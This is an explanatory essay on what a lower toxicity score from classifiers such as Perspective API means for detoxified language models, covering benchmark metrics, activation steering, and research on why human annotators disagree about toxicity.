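# What a lower toxicity score means when annotators disagree about toxicity

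## From a reader's judgment to a toxicity score

Language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, write by repeatedly predicting the next fragment of a text. They learned to do this from very large collections of writing, much of it from the web, and they can produce insults, slurs and threats. Researchers call such output toxic, and they call any method meant to reduce it detoxification. To test a method, they usually have the model write thousands of short passages with and without it, score them with an automatic toxicity classifier, and compare the results. If the score is lower with the method, they report that the model has become less toxic.

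A report of a lower toxicity score is the result of several steps. Somebody defined toxicity. Annotators (also called raters) read online comments and recorded whether each one fitted the definition. Engineers trained a classifier on those labels so that it could score texts no annotator had seen. Other researchers then changed a language model, scored its output before and after the change, and drew a conclusion from the difference.

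### The definition and the labels

Most of this research takes its definition of toxicity from Jigsaw, a Google subsidiary that runs a free classifier called Perspective API. Perspective API's *Using Machine Learning to Reduce Toxicity Online* defines a toxic comment as one that is rude, disrespectful or unreasonable and also "likely to make someone leave a discussion".

The first half of this definition concerns the text itself, and the second half is a prediction of how a reader will react, without specifying which reader. A regular on a gaming forum and a newcomer to a newspaper's comment page will put up with different things, so an annotator has to imagine a reader and guess what that reader would do.

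The instructions to annotators are looser than the definition. Welbl, Glaese and colleagues (2021), in *Challenges in Detoxifying Language Models*, reproduce a lightly adapted version with four answers: very toxic, toxic, not toxic, and "I'm not sure". The answer "toxic" covers text that is rude, disrespectful or unreasonable, "or otherwise somewhat likely to make a user leave a discussion". As Hartmann, Tonneau and colleagues (2026) point out in *Bye Bye Perspective API*, the public definition requires both rudeness and a likely departure, while either is enough under the instructions. A rude joke between old friends on a forum that makes nobody leave falls outside the definition, but an annotator who follows the instructions can mark it toxic.

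Whether toxic comments make people leave depends on who and where they are. Smirnov, Oprea and colleagues (2023) found that toxic comments reduce the activity of volunteer editors on Wikipedia. On social media, the effect can be the opposite. Hartmann and colleagues cite a 2025 experiment in which removing toxic posts from people's feeds made them spend less time there. Given these differences, it is unsurprising that annotators often label the same comment differently. Some researchers now keep every label instead of a single verdict, as Pachinger, Planitzer and colleagues (2025) did for 1,983 comments from Jigsaw's public data.

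### From labels to a score

Annotators are slow and cost money, and a large website receives more comments than any team can read. To address this, Wulczyn, Thain and Dixon (2016), in *Ex Machina*, collected human labels for more than 100,000 comments from English Wikipedia, trained a classifier on them, and used it to label 63 million more. They studied personal attacks, a narrower category than toxicity. They judged the classifier to be about as good as the pooled opinion of three crowd-workers, people who do small paid tasks online.

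Perspective API followed in 2017. Google's *When computers learn to swear* presented it as a way to help news publishers, many of whom had closed their comment sections because sorting the comments took too much labour. The tool scores a comment by its similarity to comments that people had called toxic or likely to make someone leave a discussion. Conversation AI, the research effort behind the tool, advised against using it for automated moderation because the models "make too many errors", and suggested using it to help human moderators choose what to review.

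The output is a number between 0 and 1. Perspective's documentation, which a user quotes on GitHub, explains it as the probability that a reader would perceive the comment as having the attribute in question. On that reading a score of 0.7 does not mean a nastier comment than a score of 0.5. It means, as Welbl and colleagues stress, that the classifier is more certain. (Hartmann and colleagues dispute that the number has even this much stable meaning.)

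The tool was designed to sort readers' comments, but researchers who study language models took it up because it was free, fast and already familiar. Hartmann and colleagues found 241 papers that use or examine it, including 61 that use it to evaluate language models. It closes on 31 December 2026, but benchmark results based on it remain in circulation, and newer work uses other classifiers in the same procedure.

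### Changing a model from the inside

A language model receives text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and turns each token into a list of numbers. These lists pass through a stack of layers, and each layer multiplies, adds and recombines the numbers. After the last layer, the model converts the result into a probability for every possible next token, picks a token, and repeats the process.

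A model's weights are the multipliers inside its layers. Training sets them, and they then stay the same whatever the input. Its activations are the intermediate results it computes afresh for every token. In Gemma 2 2B, a small open model from Google, each layer passes on a list of 2,304 activations per token. Researchers call this list the hidden state and treat it as a point in a space with 2,304 dimensions.

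An internal intervention changes one or the other. To change the weights, researchers usually train the model further, for instance on text with the toxic passages taken out, and the change stays in place for everything the model writes from then on. To change the activations, they leave the weights alone and alter the intermediate results while the model is writing. The commonest recipe is called activation steering. Fereidouni, Sajjad and colleagues (2026), in *GAPS*, write its basic form as

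$$h \leftarrow h + \alpha v, \qquad v = \mu_{\text{non-toxic}} - \mu_{\text{toxic}}$$

Here *h* is the hidden state, each *μ* is the average hidden state over a set of example texts, and *α* sets the strength of the steering. Suppose hidden states had only two numbers, with an average of (0.9, 0.2) on toxic examples and (0.1, 0.4) on non-toxic ones. Then *v* is (−0.8, 0.2). If the hidden state partway through a sentence is (0.7, 0.3) and *α* is 0.5, steering moves it to (0.3, 0.4). The later layers then use this new state to compute different probabilities for the next word.

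Human judgment affects this arithmetic only through the choice of example texts, and that choice often depends on a classifier's scores. *Right Token, Right Time* (Eshraghi, Gondara and colleagues, 2026) used texts with toxicity scores of at least 0.9 as toxic examples and texts with scores of at most 0.2 as neutral ones.

Other detoxification methods don't change the model's internals. A user can ask for politeness in the prompt. A developer can block a list of swear words, or generate several answers and discard those that a classifier flags as toxic. The same question about what the score means applies to these methods, and they are useful comparisons.

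### RealToxicityPrompts and its two measures

*RealToxicityPrompts* (Gehman, Gururangan and colleagues, 2020) is the standard test. It takes 100,000 sentences from a large collection of English web text, 25,000 from each quarter of Perspective's scale, and uses the first half of each sentence as a prompt. A model continues the prompt for up to 20 tokens, and Perspective scores the continuation. Perspective classifies about 22,000 of the prompts themselves as toxic.

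Models choose words partly at random, so a single continuation says little. Gehman and colleagues drew 25 for each prompt and looked at the worst. Write $s_{ij}$ for the score of continuation *j* of prompt *i*, and *N* for the number of prompts. Expected maximum toxicity is the highest score for each prompt, averaged over prompts:

$$\text{EMT} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\ \max_{1\le j\le 25} s_{ij}$$

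Toxicity probability is the share of prompts for which at least one continuation scores above 0.5:

$$\text{TP} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \mathbf{1}\!\left[\max_{1\le j\le 25} s_{ij} > 0.5\right]$$

The bracket counts as 1 when the condition holds and 0 otherwise. (Gehman and colleagues include a score of exactly 0.5, and Welbl and colleagues exclude it, which makes next to no difference.)

A toy case with three prompts and four continuations each shows how the two behave. The scores are invented.

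| Prompt | Scores before | Highest | Scores after | Highest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.05, 0.10, 0.62, 0.08 | 0.62 | 0.05, 0.10, 0.48, 0.08 | 0.48 |
| B | 0.12, 0.30, 0.21, 0.44 | 0.44 | 0.12, 0.30, 0.21, 0.44 | 0.44 |
| C | 0.91, 0.70, 0.15, 0.55 | 0.91 | 0.85, 0.20, 0.15, 0.10 | 0.85 |

Expected maximum toxicity falls from 0.66 to 0.59, a drop of about a tenth. Toxicity probability halves, from two prompts in three to one in three, because one continuation of prompt A fell from 0.62 to 0.48. Two continuations of prompt C went from above the threshold to well below it, the biggest change in the table, but this doesn't affect either measure because another continuation of that prompt scored higher.

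On the real benchmark, GPT-2, a small OpenAI model from 2019, had an expected maximum toxicity of 0.51 and a toxicity probability of 0.48 on the non-toxic prompts, and 0.75 and 0.88 on the toxic prompts. The 0.48 means that for about half of the non-toxic prompts, at least one of GPT-2's 25 continuations was scored as toxic, not that about half of all its continuations were.

The number of continuations drawn per prompt greatly affects the score, and it varies between papers. Fereidouni and colleagues drew ten per prompt, used a different classifier, and reported the share of single continuations that it labelled toxic. Their best method reduced that share from 6.52% to 0.48% in Gemma-3, a more recent Google model. If every continuation had the same independent chance of being toxic, the toxicity probability over 25 continuations, meaning the chance that at least one is toxic, would fall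 from roughly 81% to 11%. Both pairs of figures describe the same improvement, but a reader who saw them in separate papers might not realize it.

### What a lower score could mean

"The model is less toxic" can stand for at least three claims.

The most modest claim, the classifier claim, is that the classifier gives the model's output a lower toxicity score than before, on these prompts and with these settings. The benchmark tests this directly, so there is little room for doubt apart from random variation in sampling. Some researchers are careful to claim only this. Eshraghi and colleagues define success as the change in an external classifier's score, and list human evaluation among the things their study leaves out.

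The rater claim is that typical raters would object less to the output after the change than to the output before it. Most people would take "less toxic" to mean this, and Welbl and colleagues hold that human judgment must ultimately define the benefit. A lower score supports the rater claim only to the extent that the classifier's scores match raters' judgments of the texts in question. Gehman and colleagues checked this match. Three of them judged 100 web documents, and their verdicts matched Perspective's in 88% of cases, with a correlation of 0.83. On 100 passages by GPT-2, the match was 80% and the correlation 0.65. The samples are small, and three people who built a toxicity benchmark are not typical raters. Still, the classifier was trained on comments written by people, and it seems to have done somewhat worse on machine-generated text. Text from a detoxified model is different again,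 so we cannot assume that the 80% applies to it.

The word "typical" also matters in that claim because groups of people judge toxicity differently. In *Designing Toxic Content Classification for a Diversity of Perspectives*, Kumar, Kelley and colleagues surveyed 17,280 people and found that LGBTQ+ people, young adults and people who had experienced harassment were more likely than others to call a random comment toxic. A change could satisfy the average rater without helping these groups.

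One example from Eshraghi and colleagues shows how the classifier claim might hold when the rater claim does not. The prompt is a lament, full of swearing, for an online community of gamers. Without steering, the model continued with a complaint about "stupid ass people who think they are better than everyone else". With steering, it produced a complaint about drama queens and people who want attention and validation. The steered version is still contemptuous, though it no longer contains swearing. Some members of that community would surely find it easier to take, and others might find it just as insulting. Someone would have to ask them to learn how many react each way.

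The last claim is the harm claim, that people are worse off less often because of what the model writes. Supporting it requires evidence about what happens to people after they read the output, which a rating task does not provide. Jigsaw's definition points towards such evidence, because researchers can observe whether someone leaves a discussion. But the definition is written for comment threads with other people in them, and someone alone with a chatbot has no such discussion to leave. Toxicity is also only one way a text can do harm. Welbl and colleagues mention incorrect medical information, which can be polite, so a model could satisfy every rater on toxicity and still give dangerous advice.

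A fall in the score more or less establishes the classifier claim by itself, but the other two claims depend on how raters made the labels, how the classifier learned from them, and what exactly the intervention changed in the text. The question is which of the three claims the evidence on detoxification supports, and for which readers.

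## How much annotators disagree, and why

Kumar and colleagues asked five people to rate each of 107,620 comments from Twitter, Reddit and 4chan on a scale from "not at all toxic" to "extremely toxic". All five gave the same rating to only 15% of the comments. Even among comments with a median rating of "not at all toxic", the raters were unanimous about only 28%.

Annotators disagree less about ordinary comments than this suggests. Kumar and colleagues chose more comments from the part of Perspective's scale where a pilot study had found the least agreement, and a one-point difference on a five-point scale breaks unanimity. Raters would agree far more often in a yes-or-no task with randomly chosen comments, but largely because most comments are harmless and nearly everyone labels them so. Researchers therefore compare datasets using statistics that correct for the agreement expected by chance.

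### Agreement beyond chance

A common choice is Krippendorff's alpha:

$$\alpha = 1 - \frac{D_o}{D_e}$$

Here $D_o$ is the observed disagreement, and $D_e$ is the disagreement expected if the same labels were assigned to the comments at random. When every comment has the same number of yes-or-no labels, $D_o$ is the share of mismatches among all pairs of labels for the same comment. $D_e$ is the share of mismatches among all pairs of labels in the dataset, whichever comments they belong to. An alpha of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means no more agreement than chance.

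Suppose three annotators label two sets of four comments as toxic (T) or not toxic (N).

| Comment | Mixed set | Mostly harmless set |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | T T T | N N N |
| 2 | T T N | T N N |
| 3 | T N N | T N N |
| 4 | N N N | N N N |

Each comment has three pairs of labels, so each set has twelve. In both sets the annotators split on two comments. With two mismatched pairs per split, $D_o$ is 4/12, or 0.33. The mixed set has six labels of each kind, so 36 of the 66 possible pairs are mismatches, which gives a $D_e$ of 0.55 and an alpha of 0.39. The mostly harmless set has two toxic labels and ten non-toxic ones, so 20 of the 66 possible pairs are mismatches, which gives a $D_e$ of 0.30 and an alpha of −0.10. The annotators were unanimous on half the comments in both sets, but in the mostly harmless set no two annotators labeled the same comment toxic.

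For ratings on a scale, researchers usually give large disagreements more weight than small ones. Some report Fleiss's kappa instead, which corrects for chance in nearly the same way.

Agreement scores for toxicity labels are typically between 0.3 and 0.6. *ModelCitizens* (Suvarna, Chance and colleagues, 2025) collected ratings of posts about eight social groups and found alphas from 0.30 for posts about LGBTQ+ people to 0.47 for posts about women. *ToxiREX* (Schouten, Markov and Vossen, 2026), a collection of Reddit threads in six languages, reports kappas for toxicity from 0.32 in German and Dutch to 0.60 in Turkish, with an average of 0.42. *What Majority Labels Hide* (Bazaid and Zubiaga, 2026) reports agreement of 0.53 for sexism in Arabic YouTube comments.

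In HateXplain, a public collection of 20,148 posts, annotators disagreed about some kinds of posts more than others. Three crowd-workers marked each post as hateful, offensive or normal, and the collection keeps all three labels. Muhumuza, Ezra and Amiyo (2026), in *Majority Vote Silences Minority Values*, reanalysed it and found disagreement on 48.7% of the 15,383 posts in the training portion. In the smaller test portion, annotators split on 67.9% of the posts in the offensive category, 50.5% of the hateful ones and 35.5% of the normal ones. Of the 950 test posts with a split, 405 (42.6%) had only "hateful" and "offensive" labels.

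Muhumuza and colleagues conclude that annotators disagree most often about whether a post is hateful or offensive. That distinction matters less for toxicity, because most people would count both kinds of post as toxic. In the other 545 split posts, at least one annotator chose "normal", so the annotators would still have split on a little under three in ten of the test posts if they had only labeled posts as toxic or not.

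### Error, ambiguous text and missing context

Some disagreement is error. Annotators misread, get tired or click the wrong button, and one way to estimate how often this happens is to show them the same text twice. *Beyond Consensus* (Xu and Jurgens, 2026), a survey of research on annotator disagreement, cites a study of four language tasks in which annotators were inconsistent about 25% of the time.

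Bazaid and Zubiaga's annotators were individually much more consistent. Three native speakers each of Saudi, Egyptian and Moroccan Arabic judged whether comments in their own dialect were sexist. On average, they correctly labeled 98.3% of the 450 comments that had a clear answer. They also gave the same label as before to 93.4% of the 96 comments they had already seen. Yet the three annotators for each dialect disagreed with one another on 34.1% of all comments.

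Carelessness could explain part of this disagreement. When three people give yes-or-no labels and do not all agree, two of the three possible pairs are mismatches, so the share of split comments is one and a half times the share of mismatched pairs. Three people with identical views who changed their answers on 6.6% of repeated comments, as these annotators did, would therefore split on about 10% of comments. The remaining 24 percentage points need another explanation. But if they had changed their answers 25% of the time, they would have split on more than a third of comments without any difference of opinion. Only repeated comments can distinguish these cases, and there were few of them here.

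Other disagreements come from the text itself. In *Quantifying and Predicting Disagreement in Graded Human Ratings*, Zhang and Çöltekin (2026) describe a comment that condemns men who call their girlfriends degrading names but repeats those names. Three raters found it inoffensive and two found it offensive. Zhang and Çöltekin suggest that some raters react to the words and others to the intention behind them.

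To separate such clashes from a mild spread of opinion, they propose an opposition index for each text:

$$\text{Index} = 2\cdot\min(P_{\text{low}}, P_{\text{high}})\cdot(1-P_{\text{mid}})$$

The three *P*s are the shares of raters at the low end, the high end and the middle of the scale. The comment about girlfriends has an index of 2 × 0.4 × 1 = 0.8. If one in five raters had chosen the low end, one in five the high end and three in five the middle, the index would be 0.16.

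Zhang and Çöltekin also trained models to predict from the wording alone how widely the ratings of a text would vary. The rank correlation between predicted and actual variation was about 0.3 on Kumar and colleagues' toxicity ratings and up to 0.45 on a set of hate speech ratings. Wording therefore accounts for some of the disagreement. The rest could come from the raters, from which five people happened to rate a comment, or from aspects of the text that the models missed.

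Annotators often see a comment without the conversation around it. Adding context gives them more evidence but also more to interpret, and in two studies it did not reliably reduce disagreement. Suvarna and colleagues had GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, write a preceding and a following comment for each post. With this context, members of the group a post was about disagreed with outsiders less often over posts about Asian and Black people, but more often over posts about the other six groups. Invented context may be a poor substitute for real context, but Schouten and colleagues showed their annotators the original Reddit threads, and agreement on toxicity was no better than usual.

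### An attempt to sort disagreements by cause

Schouten and colleagues asked annotators to explain their disagreements, which most studies don't do. Annotators first recorded whether a comment might be toxic. If they found a toxic implication, they answered questions about it, such as whom it concerned and whether it attributed a situation, a quality or a behaviour to that target. The annotators later reviewed their answers for 47 English comments and assigned a cause to each difference.

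The annotators gave the same answer about what the comment attributed to its target for 38% of the comments. For another 11%, they said the difference was due to error. For 23%, the answers differed but were all correct. For example, in a comment about religion, President Erdoğan and the earthquake in Turkey, one annotator recorded the implication that Muslim Turks had been harmed, while the others recorded bad behaviour by Erdoğan or his government. For 15%, the annotators had understood the comment differently but accepted each other's readings as valid. For the remaining 13%, at least part of the disagreement fitted none of these descriptions, usually because an annotator rejected another's interpretation outright.

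This suggests that disagreement is not mostly noise, but the evidence is limited because Schouten and colleagues included only comments on which the annotators already agreed about toxicity. Their results explain why people give different reasons for the same verdict, but not why they reach different verdicts. The annotators were also judging their own work, and may have been too willing to accept readings as valid.

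Raters who agree that a comment is toxic often disagree about why. Kumar and colleagues let raters label a toxic comment as an insult, a threat, profanity, sexual harassment or an identity attack, choosing as many categories as they liked. When all five raters considered a comment toxic, they chose identical sets of categories only 0.4% of the time.

### Different thresholds and different values

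Two people can understand a comment the same way and still label it differently. They may have different thresholds, with one requiring more hostility before calling anything toxic. Or they may disagree about what is objectionable. For example, one may regard religious advice on women's dress as ordinary piety, while the other regards it as sexist. These two raters hold different values, but neither is necessarily stricter overall.

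HateXplain provides some evidence that annotators apply different thresholds, because they also highlighted the words that justified their label. Muhumuza and colleagues compared the highlights of pairs who disagreed over "hateful" and "offensive" with those of pairs who chose the same label. They measured overlap as the number of words both annotators highlighted divided by the number either did. It averaged 0.59 for pairs with different labels and 0.57 for pairs with the same label, a difference well within chance. Some pairs highlighted exactly the same words and still chose different labels. Misreading is therefore an unlikely explanation for many of the disagreements, although even a careless annotator would highlight the one glaring slur in a short post. Muhumuza and colleagues could not rule out noise or trace the thresholds to culture, because they had only three annotators per post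 and no information about the annotators' backgrounds.

The Arabic data show more clearly how much disagreement comes from differences in strictness. Of the three Moroccan annotators, the most lenient called 33.2% of the comments sexist and the strictest 55.3%. These two must have disagreed on at least 22.1% of the comments, even if they would have ranked them all in the same order from least to most sexist. The Moroccan group split on 34.8% of its comments, so strictness may account for most of its disagreement. The three Egyptian annotators were almost equally strict, calling between 32.4% and 36.2% of their comments sexist, but they still split on 29.5%. Since they called about the same number of comments sexist but picked different ones, their disagreement has to come from error, different readings or different values. Error is a minor part of it, because they did well on the clear and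 repeated comments.

### Raters' identities and beliefs

If values matter, ratings should vary with who the rater is. For *Annotators with Attitudes*, Sap, Swayamdipta and colleagues (2021) asked 641 people in the United States to rate the same 15 posts for offensiveness and racism, and then to answer questions about themselves and their beliefs. Five posts contained swearing, five expressed prejudice against Black people without any swear words, and five were in African American English (AAE), a variety of English that many Black Americans speak, with its own grammar and vocabulary.

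Raters' beliefs predicted their ratings of the prejudiced posts better than their race did. The more strongly raters endorsed racist beliefs on a standard questionnaire, the less offensive they found these posts. The correlation was −0.51, so racist beliefs account for about a quarter of the variation between raters. Conservative politics had a correlation of −0.37 and accounts for about 14% of the variation. Black raters gave the posts an average of 3.85 out of 5, slightly higher than white raters' 3.59. On the AAE posts, the rater's race made no significant difference to offensiveness ratings. Conservatives and people with traditional values, however, found swearing somewhat more offensive than others did.

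The first study's fifteen hand-picked posts are a narrow basis for general conclusions. In a second study with 173 raters and 571 posts, Sap and colleagues again found that people with more racist beliefs gave prejudiced posts lower ratings, but raters' politics, race and gender were no longer significantly associated with those ratings.

Kumar and colleagues instead ran a far larger survey with a broad mix of comments. They estimated how each trait changes the odds that a rater calls a random comment at least moderately toxic, holding the other traits constant. The odds were 1.64 times as high for LGBTQ+ people as for other people, and 1.48 times as high for people who had been targets of toxic content as for those who hadn't. They were 1.84 times as high for people who considered religion very important as for people who considered it unimportant. People who had witnessed toxic content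 had lower odds than people who hadn't (0.78 times as high), possibly because they had grown used to it. Conservatives and liberals hardly differed. This doesn't necessarily contradict Sap and colleagues, because conservatives' greater tolerance of racial prejudice and lower tolerance of swearing could cancel out in a mixed set of comments.

These studies do not show how people rate comments about their own group. For *Is Your Toxicity My Toxicity?* (2022), Goyal, Rosen and colleagues had three pools of people rate 25,500 news comments: African American raters, LGBTQ raters, and a control pool of people who were neither. Five raters from each pool rated every comment. On average, the pools barely differed. The control pool's odds of giving a more toxic rating were 0.96 times those of the LGBTQ pool, and its difference from the African American pool was not statistically significant.

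The pools differed more on individual comments than on average. On about one comment in eight, the mean rating of the African American or LGBTQ pool differed from that of the control pool by at least one point on a four-point scale. It was higher about as often as it was lower, so the differences cancel out in the average. Of the comments with such a gap, 71% mentioned an identity, compared with 49% of those with no gap. With only five raters in each pool, even pools of similar people would sometimes differ this much, but chance alone would not make the gaps more common on comments that mention an identity.

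Suvarna and colleagues found a clearer direction in the disagreement. They asked 828 people in the United States how toxic short machine-written posts would be to the group each post was about. The groups were women and Asian, Black, Jewish, Latino, LGBTQ+, Mexican and Muslim people. Three members of the group and three outsiders rated each post. Members and outsiders reached different verdicts on 27.5% of posts. Outsiders gave higher toxicity ratings than members to posts about Black people, LGBTQ+ people and women. They gave lower ratings to posts about Asian people, more often missing harm that members saw. For posts about Latino, Mexican and Muslim people, disagreements were split more evenly between the two directions.

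LGBTQ+ people were thus more sensitive than other raters in Kumar and colleagues' survey but less sensitive in *ModelCitizens*. But the tasks differed. Kumar and colleagues asked people for their own reactions to comments on any subject. Suvarna and colleagues asked about harm to a particular group, so members could draw on their own experience while outsiders had to guess. An outsider who is unsure may well call a comment harmful to be safe. Both results could be true, and neither supports a general rule that the targets of a comment see more toxicity in it than other people do.

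### How little demographics say about one person

A difference between groups does not necessarily help predict what any one member will do. Assuming that it does is called the ecological fallacy. Orlikowski, Röttger and colleagues (2023) tested how much this matters for toxicity in *The Ecological Fallacy in Annotation*. They trained a model to predict each person's labels, using 111,780 ratings by 5,002 people from Kumar and colleagues' data. Adding information about gender, age, education or sexual orientation, one at a time, did not significantly improve the predictions, and the real groups worked no better than random groups. On a scale where 100 is perfect, the score for predicting women's labels was 62.2 without gender, 62.3 with it and 62.4 with random groups.

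The model had already seen other ratings by the same people, though, and those may have given it all the information that their demographics could. *Beyond Demographics* (Orlikowski, Pei and colleagues, 2025) also tested on people whose ratings the model had never seen. The study combined five datasets, on offensiveness, politeness, intimacy, sentiment and the safety of chatbot conversations, with 147,297 ratings by 2,614 people. For new raters, adding age, gender, race and education to the text made a negligible difference. For familiar raters, demographics helped a little and an identification number helped much more. The benefit of demographics came mainly from raters with a unique combination of traits, which allowed the model to identify them individually.

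These results do not contradict the group differences. Take a comment that a typical rater has a 30% chance of calling toxic. With odds 1.64 times as high, an otherwise similar LGBTQ+ rater has a chance of about 41%. A thousand such raters would give about 110 more toxic labels than a thousand typical raters, but the best guess for any one of them is still "not toxic", as it is for a typical rater. A researcher who recruits one person from each group therefore cannot assume that person's label represents the group's view.

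It is less certain how widely the negative results apply. The 2023 study used a broad mix of comments, and Orlikowski and colleagues expect group membership to matter more when the comments are about the groups in question, as Goyal and colleagues' results suggest. Neither study gave the model information about annotators' beliefs, which had the stronger association with ratings in Sap and colleagues' work. A model may also fail to learn a connection that exists. The two studies do show that a few census categories are a poor substitute for asking people what they think.

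### When disagreement counts as error

Whether a dissenting label is a mistake depends on what the annotators were supposed to do. Röttger, Vidgen and colleagues (2021) distinguish two kinds of instructions in *Two Contrasting Data Annotation Paradigms for Subjective NLP Tasks*. Under descriptive instructions, annotators give their own view, and the resulting dataset works like an opinion survey. Annotators given prescriptive instructions must apply a single view, specified in detail, whether or not they share it.

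Two annotators might disagree about whether a joke that mocks a politician is toxic. Under descriptive instructions, which ask annotators for their own opinions, both labels can be correct, and only inattention or a misunderstanding would count as error. Under a rule that mockery of public figures is not toxic, the annotator who chose "toxic" is wrong. If the rule doesn't mention public figures, the disagreement has exposed a gap that the rule's writers need to fix.

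*On the Challenges of Building Datasets for Hate Speech Detection* (2023) recommends prescriptive instructions for content moderation, where a platform wants to enforce one policy. Someone who wants to know how the public will receive a text needs descriptive instructions. *Let Guidelines Guide You* (2024) proposes that annotators note which rule they applied to each text. This makes prescriptive labels easier to check, because a supervisor can see whether two annotators who disagree applied different rules or read the same rule differently.

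Annotators can disagree even when they have detailed rules. Bazaid and Zubiaga gave their annotators a definition of sexism, a list of eight types with examples, and pairs of similar comments in which one counted as sexist and the other did not. The annotators still disagreed on a third of the comments.

Jigsaw's instructions for toxicity fall between the two kinds. They define the word, which is prescriptive, but whether a comment is "rude" or "unreasonable" depends mostly on what the annotator finds acceptable. Goyal and colleagues, who work at Google and Jigsaw, used the same definition and treated differences between their pools as genuine differences in perspective. But to join a pool, annotators had to answer at least 75% of a set of test questions correctly, and the recruiting company then chose the highest scorers. The test left out ambiguous examples about the groups under study,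 but on every other subject it could have excluded people who understood the task and had a different idea of what is toxic.

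## How many labels become one score

A classifier needs one target for each text it learns from, so its developers have to merge the annotators' labels before training starts. *The Perspectivist Paradigm Shift* (2024) describes the usual practice, which is to collect several labels per text and reduce them to a single "ground truth". Developers mostly do this by majority vote or by taking the fraction of raters who said "toxic". With five raters, the two methods give these results:

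| Raters who said "toxic" | Majority label | Fraction |
|---|---|---|
| 0 of 5 | not toxic | 0.0 |
| 2 of 5 | not toxic | 0.4 |
| 3 of 5 | toxic | 0.6 |
| 5 of 5 | toxic | 1.0 |

Under majority vote, a text that three of five raters called toxic gets the same label as one that all five called toxic, and the opposite label from one that two called toxic. The fraction of raters who called a text toxic preserves these distinctions, but five raters give only a rough estimate of the fraction in a larger pool. If 60% of a large pool would call a text toxic, five raters drawn at random from it will produce a "not toxic" majority about 32% of the time.

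Jigsaw's public data include about two million comments from Civil Comments, a commenting platform that closed in 2017. Each comment's toxicity label is the fraction of raters who considered it toxic, according to Sketch Engine's *Toxicity Corpus*. Jigsaw also released the individual ratings. VentureBeat's *Jigsaw releases data set to spur development of AI that detects toxic* reports that Jigsaw suggested weighting raters by expertise or background might make classifiers more accurate, but left this to later work. Using the plain fraction weights all raters equally, which is also a choice about whose opinion counts.

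### What a classifier learns from fractions

During training, the classifier produces a number *p* between 0 and 1 for each text, and an algorithm adjusts its weights to reduce a penalty for being wrong. The usual penalty is cross-entropy:

$$L = -f\log p - (1-f)\log(1-p)$$

Here *f* is the fraction of raters who said "toxic". The penalty is smallest when the classifier's output *p* equals *f*. If *f* is 0.6, the penalty is 0.67 for an output of 0.6 and 0.98 for a more confident output of 0.9. The classifier cannot memorize every text, so its best output is the average fraction among texts it cannot tell apart. That average estimates the chance that a rater drawn from the same pool would call such a text toxic.

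With majority labels, *f* is always 0 or 1, and the classifier's score instead estimates the chance that most of the raters would say "toxic". Suppose the text a model produces changes from text that 40% of raters would call toxic to text that 20% would. A perfect classifier trained on fractions would lower its score by half, from 0.40 to 0.20. For the same change, one trained on the majority votes of five independent raters would lower its score by about four-fifths, from 0.32 to 0.06.

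Neither number measures severity. Almost every rater will recognize "you're an idiot" as rude, so its fraction will be close to 1. A veiled threat that only four in ten raters recognize has a fraction of 0.4, though most people would find it worse to receive than the insult.

Both numbers also depend on who is in the pool of raters. If 70% of one group and 20% of another would call a comment toxic, the expected fraction of toxic labels is 0.30 when the first group makes up a fifth of the raters and 0.45 when it makes up half. A classifier trained on the second pool's labels should therefore score the same comment 50% higher, even though nobody has changed their mind.

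### How much accuracy disagreement takes away

Toxicity classifiers look very accurate on the standard tests. Researchers often report ROC AUC, the chance that the classifier gives a randomly chosen toxic text a higher score than a randomly chosen non-toxic one. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect ranking gives 1. In *The Disagreement Deconvolution*, Gordon, Zhou and colleagues (2021) examined the best published result on Jigsaw's comments, which was 0.95 at the time. That test counts a text as toxic if its merged label is "toxic", so it ignores the opinions of outvoted raters.

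Gordon and colleagues wanted to compare the classifier with every rater's opinion instead, but first they had to separate opinions from slips. They defined a rater's primary label as the one that person would give most often if asked about the same text again and again. Jigsaw's data contain 100,696 cases in which a rater labeled a comment more than once. If a rater departs from the primary label with probability *p*, two answers to the same yes-or-no question will differ with probability

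$$r = 2p(1-p)$$

On comments that 55% to 60% of raters had called toxic, raters contradicted themselves 29.1% of the time, which gives a *p* of about 0.18. Removing that much noise from a comment with six "toxic" labels and four "not toxic" ones changes the split from 60:40 to roughly 65:35, so most of the disagreement on such a comment is stable.

A hypothetical classifier that always predicts the majority label correctly would score a perfect 1.0 on the standard test. Against the raters' primary labels, its ROC AUC was 0.73, and it caught only 49% of the "toxic" judgments. Slightly more than half of all stable "toxic" opinions were therefore about comments that most raters considered acceptable. A real classifier, built to a popular design from a public competition, fell from 0.97 on the standard test to 0.73 against the primary labels. Scores fell little on tasks with less room for opinion.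 The hypothetical classifier still agreed with 99.7% of primary labels about which sense of a word a sentence used, and with 91.1% about what a small photograph showed.

The 0.73 is probably somewhat too low. Gordon and colleagues checked their correction on comments that the same people had rated at least three times, and it closed only about a third of the gap between the uncorrected ROC AUC and the ideal one. Their alternative method of estimating noise gave 0.81. They also describe 0.73 as the best any classifier could achieve, but that holds only for classifiers that give a yes-or-no verdict. A classifier that output the exact fraction of raters who object would do better, because it could rank a comment that four in ten raters object to above one that nobody objects to.

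Benchmarks often lose this advantage. Toxicity probability, for example, depends only on whether a score exceeds 0.5. Every continuation from a detoxified model could score below 0.5 while a large minority of raters still objected to many of them.

### Probability and calibration

According to Perspective's documentation, as quoted on GitHub, a score of 0.8 means that eight out of ten people would find the comment toxic. Rieder and Skop (2021) also describe the scores as probabilities in *The fabrics of machine moderation*, a study of how Google built and runs the tool.

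A toxicity score can be read as a probability only if the classifier is calibrated. A classifier is calibrated on a set of texts if, for example, 70% of those with a score of 0.7 are labelled toxic. Vidgen, Staton and colleagues (2020) report in *Recalibrating classifiers for interpretable abusive content detection* that Jigsaw calibrated Perspective with isotonic regression, which converts raw outputs into observed rates of toxicity without changing the order of the texts. They understood the main aim to be keeping a threshold such as 0.8 useful for moderators whenever Jigsaw updated the model.

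Six years later, Hartmann and colleagues call the scores uncalibrated. They point out that Jigsaw had scaled the scores on a set of comments that was half toxic and half non-toxic, a balance no real forum has. In their view, the score does not correspond to the prevalence of toxicity, its severity, or the level of agreement among annotators.

The two descriptions are compatible, because a score calibrated on one set of texts does not stay calibrated on a set with a different share of toxic ones. Suppose Jigsaw's set had 1,000 toxic and 1,000 non-toxic comments, and that 70 of the toxic and 30 of the non-toxic ones scored about 0.7. Then 70% of the comments with that score were toxic, as calibration requires. On a forum with 1,000 toxic and 9,000 non-toxic comments of the same kinds, 70 toxic and 270 non-toxic comments would score about 0.7, so only about 21% of them would be toxic.

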